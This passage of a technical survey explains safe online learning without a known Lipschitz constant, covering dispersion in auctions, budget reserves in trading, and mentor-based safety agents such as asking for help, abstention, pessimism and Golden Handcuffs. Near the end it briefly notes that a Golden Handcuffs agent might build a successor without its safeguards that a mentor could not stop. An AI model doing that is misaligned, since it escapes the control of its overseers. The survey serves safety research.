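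Dispersion doesn't certify a single trial, because it limits how many payoffs jump near a given bid without identifying which ones. In the example, 400 of the 10,000 auctions may turn from a win into a loss when the bidder lowers its bid by a cent or two, and the bidder can't know beforehand whether a given auction is one of them. The condition also fails in the first auction example if the rival bids 0.60 every time. All 10,000 jumps then fall at 0.60, so k is 10,000 and the bound is useless.

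Dispersion often relies on bounded densities too. If the positions of the jumps are drawn independently from distributions with bounded density, they are unlikely to bunch together. But sometimes the program's own random choices spread the jumps out. Balcan and colleagues show that this happens with high probability for a family of programs that solve certain optimisation problems, whatever problems the programs receive.

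The 2019 paper by Balcan and colleagues uses dispersion to estimate how much a bidder could gain by misreporting its value for an item. Their method checks only a grid of true and reported values, and dispersion ensures that the grid doesn't miss a large gain. The method covers first-price auctions if the bidders' values have bounded densities. The estimate is an average over the possible rivals, so it is useful for comparing auction designs but can't guarantee the result of the next auction.

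### When other traders respond

So far we have assumed that a change in the learner's bid or price doesn't affect what others do later, and the theorems often assume this too. In the bilateral trade model, a new buyer and seller arrive every round. In their work on dispersion, Balcan and colleagues mention the common assumption that buyers don't keep returning for the same items, so they have no reason to trick the seller into lower prices. But according to the 2019 paper, an auction in which bidding honestly is the best strategy can lose this property if the organiser uses the bids to set the terms of later auctions.

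Such responses can create new jumps. Suppose a seller sets its reserve price, the lowest price it will accept, to whatever would have earned the most from the last ten bids. Seven of those bids were 0.20, and the other three, all from the same bidder, were 0.66. A reserve of 0.20 would have sold all ten items for a total of 2.00. A reserve of 0.66 would have sold three for a total of 1.98, so the seller chooses 0.20.

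If the bidder had bid 0.67 instead, the higher reserve would have earned 2.01, and the seller would have chosen 0.67. Raising the bids by one cent more than triples the reserve price. Suppose the bidder values the next item at 0.70 and has no rivals, so it pays the reserve price. Its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.03, which makes L at least 47.

More data wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Two reserve prices can earn almost the same amount over a million bids, so a slight shift in the bids can change which one earns more. The bidder also gets no warning, since its payoff stays at 0.50 until the seller switches. To predict the switch, the bidder would have to know the seller's rule and the other bids.

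The 2023 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues partly allows for such responses, because the distribution of the traders' limits may depend on the platform's past actions. But its regret measure compares the platform with a fixed price applied to the limits that traders actually had, without accounting for how they would have behaved if the platform had used that price from the start. A platform can therefore have low regret while its pricing makes the market worse.

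### Budgets instead of smoothness

Some financial requirements don't need a Lipschitz bound. A bidder in a first-price auction never pays more than its bid, so if it has 5 dollars left, it can try any bid up to 5 dollars without exceeding its budget. A minimum return requirement can work the same way. If every item is worth 1 dollar and the bidder wants at least 1.25 dollars of value for each dollar it spends, any bid up to 0.80 dollars meets the requirement, whether it wins or loses.

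In both cases, a known limit on the cost of a trial replaces smoothness. The return example also requires the bidder to know what the item is worth. An advertiser who has to guess how many clicks will lead to a sale can't be sure a bid of 0.80 is safe.

The requirement to earn 0.10 in every auction was harder to meet because a single losing bid broke it. Applying the requirement to the running average instead makes it manageable. If the highest rival bid is still 0.60 each time, the bidder can first win twice at 0.70, then search for a better bid by repeatedly halving the range between its highest losing bid and its lowest winning bid.

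| Auction | Bid | Payoff | Surplus above 0.10 per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The bidder finds the best bid, and its average payoff never falls below 0.10. It can do this without L because a losing bid uses up exactly 10 cents of surplus, however far it is from a winning one. But the bidder must have a bid that will keep winning when the surplus runs low. If the rival raised its bid to 0.75, the bidder could no longer rely on 0.70 to earn the surplus back.

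*A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade* (Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reserve for a trading platform. The platform may pay the seller more than it charges the buyer, as long as its total profit over all rounds isn't negative. Subsidising some trades with the profit from others can produce up to twice the gain from trade that the best single price yields.

The algorithm first builds up a profit. It then spends some of it while estimating the gain from many pairs of prices, and settles on a mix of pairs that roughly breaks even. If the joint density is bounded, regret grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

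The reserve covers the losses from experiments, but Lunghi and colleagues still need the density bound for their theorem. They prove that regret can grow linearly without it, because a small shift in the two prices can sharply reduce expected profit. Their guarantee that total profit won't be negative holds only with high probability.

A platform that needed to be certain of staying within budget could stop subsidising trades whenever its reserve was below 1, and charge buyers more than it paid sellers until the reserve was back to at least 1. Prices lie between 0 and 1, so no trade can lose more than 1, and the platform's total profit could never become negative, whatever the traders did. The theorem about regret wouldn't cover this modified algorithm.

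This works only where a single trade has a known maximum loss. Someone who sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later has no maximum loss, because the share price can rise without limit.

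## Learning safely without a known constant

Feature-based prediction, coarse-grained smoothness and dispersion relax the Lipschitz bound, but each still limits how outcomes vary with distance. Other researchers have looked elsewhere for safety information, designing learners that ask a mentor, decline to act, or treat anything new as dangerous.

### Why trying everything is fatal

A learner with no prior assumptions could explore until it was sure that it had missed nothing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this ends with the learner destroyed or incapacitated. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they then are, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen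 into a hole and can't get out can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the hole.

The theorem assumes that no strategy earns nearly maximal reward forever. Every event then either eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to cause its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities.

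To see why, suppose an agent has pressed a red button five times without benefit and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after a sixth press. The agent would do badly there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pressing the button for as long as it can. If each press carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 500 presses is below 1%.

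The theorem covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A Lipschitz bound rules out many environments in advance, so a learner that relies on one can leave some actions untried. The theorem also doesn't cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, because AIXI may stop exploring if it calculates that exploring further would lower that reward. It may therefore never find a better strategy.

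Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers. But when it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, so it may still do something new and dangerous that it expects to go well.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

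*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. This is much stricter than requiring a good average. If each round carries a 0.1% risk, the average round is 99.9% safe, but the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. The paper defines regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

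In each round the learner sees a situation, described by n numerical features, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never observes how risky its actions were. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight. In a random fraction of rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that gave a different answer.
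2. In the other rounds it picks a policy at random according to the weights and notes which action that policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

The first two steps limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the third limits the harm when it does. The limit on harm comes from an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · d(x, x′), compared with using the mentor's answer for x. With L = 2 and a distance threshold of 0.01, one mistake raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

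Both regret and the rate of queries approach zero as T grows if the learner knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. A finite VC dimension, a looser measure of complexity, is also enough if the situations don't bunch together. This condition on the situations is a bound on density, like the one in bilateral trade, so clustering on round numbers can break it too.

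The theorem sets the threshold and limits the cost. For a million rounds, with the unstated constants and logarithms set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Features | Threshold | Share of rounds with a query | Regret bound, per unit of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 72% | 0.52 |

With ten features, it would take about 10^42 rounds to bring the share of rounds with a query down to 10%. The result therefore shows that a learner can become self-sufficient in principle, but a learner with many features would need a mentor for a very long time.

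The algorithm doesn't use L, because its threshold shrinks as T grows and eventually becomes small enough for any finite L. But knowing the risk in a particular run still requires L. With one feature, a million rounds and L = 100, the regret bound is 1, which allows catastrophe with probability 1.

### Where similarity comes back in

Local generalisation is less restrictive than a Lipschitz bound on safety. Black ice can make fast driving suddenly deadly, but if the mentor drives slowly on both wet and icy roads, the advice for wet roads still works on ice. A jump in safety matters only where the mentor's action changes. An earlier version of the paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024), assumed Lipschitz payoffs. The current version proves that if payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L and the mentor always makes the best choice, local generalisation holds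 with constant 2L.

Some assumption like local generalisation is necessary. Plaut and colleagues describe a mentor who takes one action everywhere except in a single narrow interval, where the other action is right and any mistake is fatal. A learner that rarely asks for help will probably never ask inside the interval, so it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake. The mentor's policy is simple, but that doesn't help without local generalisation. But local generalisation isn't enough by itself. If the correct action can change arbitrarily often, a learner whose query rate tends to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if it knows L.

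*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which an action can make other states permanently unreachable. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate of queries again goes to zero. The paper illustrates the similarity assumption with X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a good encoding would place the two cases far apart.

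They stress that the learner doesn't need the encoding itself, only the distance to the nearest earlier query. This is of limited help, because somebody still has to supply distances that reflect the jump. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may well flag an X-ray from a new kind of machine, but it is much less likely to detect that two ordinary-looking spots fall on opposite sides of a threshold it hasn't been given.

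In a discrete environment, the algorithm can be safe even if distances between states aren't useful. Once the threshold is smaller than the shortest distance between two states, the learner acts alone only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in that exact state. The learner then copies the mentor perfectly for any value of L, but it has to ask the mentor at least once in every state it visits. Two methods from 2019, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, also learn from a mentor without a metric, by assuming finitely many states. Their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are tolerable for a small warehouse but far too large to be useful when the states are the possible contents of a command line.

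### Declining to act

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the learner abstain instead. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which always earns zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

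They assume that the expected reward for committing is Lipschitz in the input and positive at one familiar input, the origin. Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Over T rounds, the algorithm trusts the region within ln T of the origin and divides it into cubes of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)). It abstains from everything outside. Inside, it abstains only if

average reward so far + statistical error + L · √n · w < 0,

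where the average covers earlier commitments in the same cube. The last term allows for variation within the cube. With one feature, a million rounds and L = 1, it is 0.01. If the average in a cube is −0.5 and the statistical error is 0.3, the sum is −0.19, so the learner never commits there again.

Unlike SafeOpt, which tries an action only after showing that it is safe, this algorithm keeps committing inside the trusted region until it has shown that committing is harmful. It always commits in a cube it has never tried, because the statistical error there is infinite. The example has about 2,800 cubes, and a single commitment near the edge of the region could lose almost 14. If the warehouse robot could decline each tile it came to, this algorithm might send it into the pit several times before learning to decline that tile.

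The Lipschitz constant L therefore limits how much a trial can lose and lets the algorithm use one average for a whole cube, but it doesn't certify that a trial is safe. Even with abstention, the algorithm needs to know L, the noise level and T. Abstention also changes which choice of L is cautious. A larger L makes the learner more careful in SafeOpt, but here it makes it harder to prove that a cube is harmful, so the learner commits more often.

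The main theorem bounds expected regret, which here means lost reward compared with always choosing the better of the two options. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows at most like

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance from the origin ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise level. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region and the second covers rewards missed outside it. Divided by T, both shrink to zero, though slowly. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T. With the factors in front set to 1, the first term drops below T after about 24 million rounds for one feature, and after about 10^20 rounds for two. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but the bound by itself is no reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

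Liaw and Plaut also show that some caution is necessary. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But even a cautious learner can fail. Suppose every input is at distance T, and committing earns either 1 everywhere or 1 − L · T at that distance. Committing once would reveal which, but could lose about as much reward as the whole run can earn.

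### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a mentor but no metric. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a level β, then judges each plan by the worst result that any selected model predicts.

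Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they predict that a plan will earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the agent consults only the first model and values the plan at 0.9. With β = 0.95, it consults all three and values the plan at 0.1. The agent also estimates what the mentor would earn, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their probabilities. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the value of its own best plan by more than a random amount. If the estimate is 0.6 and the plan above is the agent's best, the agent will probably defer with β = 0.95 and will act with β = 0.5.

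The theorem on unprecedented events applies to any event E that a computer can recognise within a known limit on computing effort. For a suitable set of world-models and any δ above zero, there is a β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action that immediately causes E unless E has happened before. The designers need to know how hard E is to recognise, but they don't have to define it. The result assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

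In a 2020 forum post with the same title, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen, concedes that the agent is intractable and that he doesn't know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough to be surely safe. Rohin Shah's stronger objection, in a comment on the post, is that with β that high, the agent might always defer. The theorem that deferral dies out rules out deferring forever, but it gives no deadline, so the agent could still defer throughout any period its owners care about. Choosing β is therefore difficult in the same way as choosing L was. It has to be high enough to be safe and low enough to let the agent act, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a value.

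### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst case over many models with a simpler method. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −P is possible, where P is a large penalty. (They call this number L, but it is unrelated to Lipschitz constants.) Once the agent is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over until that value recovers.

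This gives a firmer safety guarantee, with no probability of failure. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If the penalty P is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in K doubles the penalty required, so an event that takes 20 bits to describe, less than three characters of ordinary text, needs a penalty of more than a million.

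Program length now replaces distance, so the method would treat the first deletion of a system directory as new even if the command differed from a harmless one by a single space. But K depends on the programming language designers use to measure it. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which is negligible in theory, but designers have to account for it when they choose P.

Unlike the 2020 paper, this one proves how fast the agent learns. The agent is competitive with the best of several mentors at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The paper also bounds the expected number of safety overrides, which answers part of the objection about endless deferral. Mentors still act often, because the agent hands control to a random one at intervals to explore. With the schedule in the theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time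 around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth, even without any safety overrides.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it won't be the first to achieve something its mentors can't. And it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

### An unfamiliar order

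Suppose a program that sells shares for clients has handled only limit orders, which name the lowest price the client will accept. A client now sends a stop order, which should trigger a sale only once the price falls to a named level. The shares trade at $100 and the order names $90. If the program treats this as a limit order, it sells immediately, although the client wanted to keep the shares unless the price fell to $90.

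| Method | What it does with the stop order | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Asks a broker if the order is far enough from earlier ones | A broker, suitable distances, and a simple class of policies that includes the broker's |
| Abstention (Liaw and Plaut) | Declines it outside the trusted region, and inside tries it until the evidence shows harm | L, the noise level, the number of orders to come, and a harmless way to decline |
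| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | Probably defers to a broker, if a likely enough model predicts a heavy loss | A broker, a set of models that includes the real market, a suitable β, and enormous computing power |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Leaves the first stop orders to a broker, if P is large enough | A safe broker, a suitable P, and a workable approximation of an uncomputable agent |

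The program that asks for help relies on the distances between orders. If these reflect only the share, the quantity and the price, the stop order is at distance zero from an ordinary limit order at 90, so the program treats it as familiar and sells. A designer can prevent this by making a difference in order type count as a large distance, but only after realising that order types matter.

The abstaining program has a different problem, which is that declining to act can lose the client money. If the share price falls to 60 dollars while the order goes unfilled, the client loses the 30 dollars per share that the stop order might have saved. Liaw and Plaut's model sets the reward for abstaining at exactly zero, which fits a robot that can stand still better than a broker whose client can lose money while waiting.

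The Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't need anyone to anticipate stop orders, but it may need more than one demonstration before handling them itself. If P is 1,000 times the minimum for this event, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't handle a stop order on its own initiative until brokers have handled at least 36. The same limit would apply to a harmless new event that was equally easy to describe, such as the first order in a new currency. If the brokers misread stop orders, the agent would learn the same mistake from their examples.
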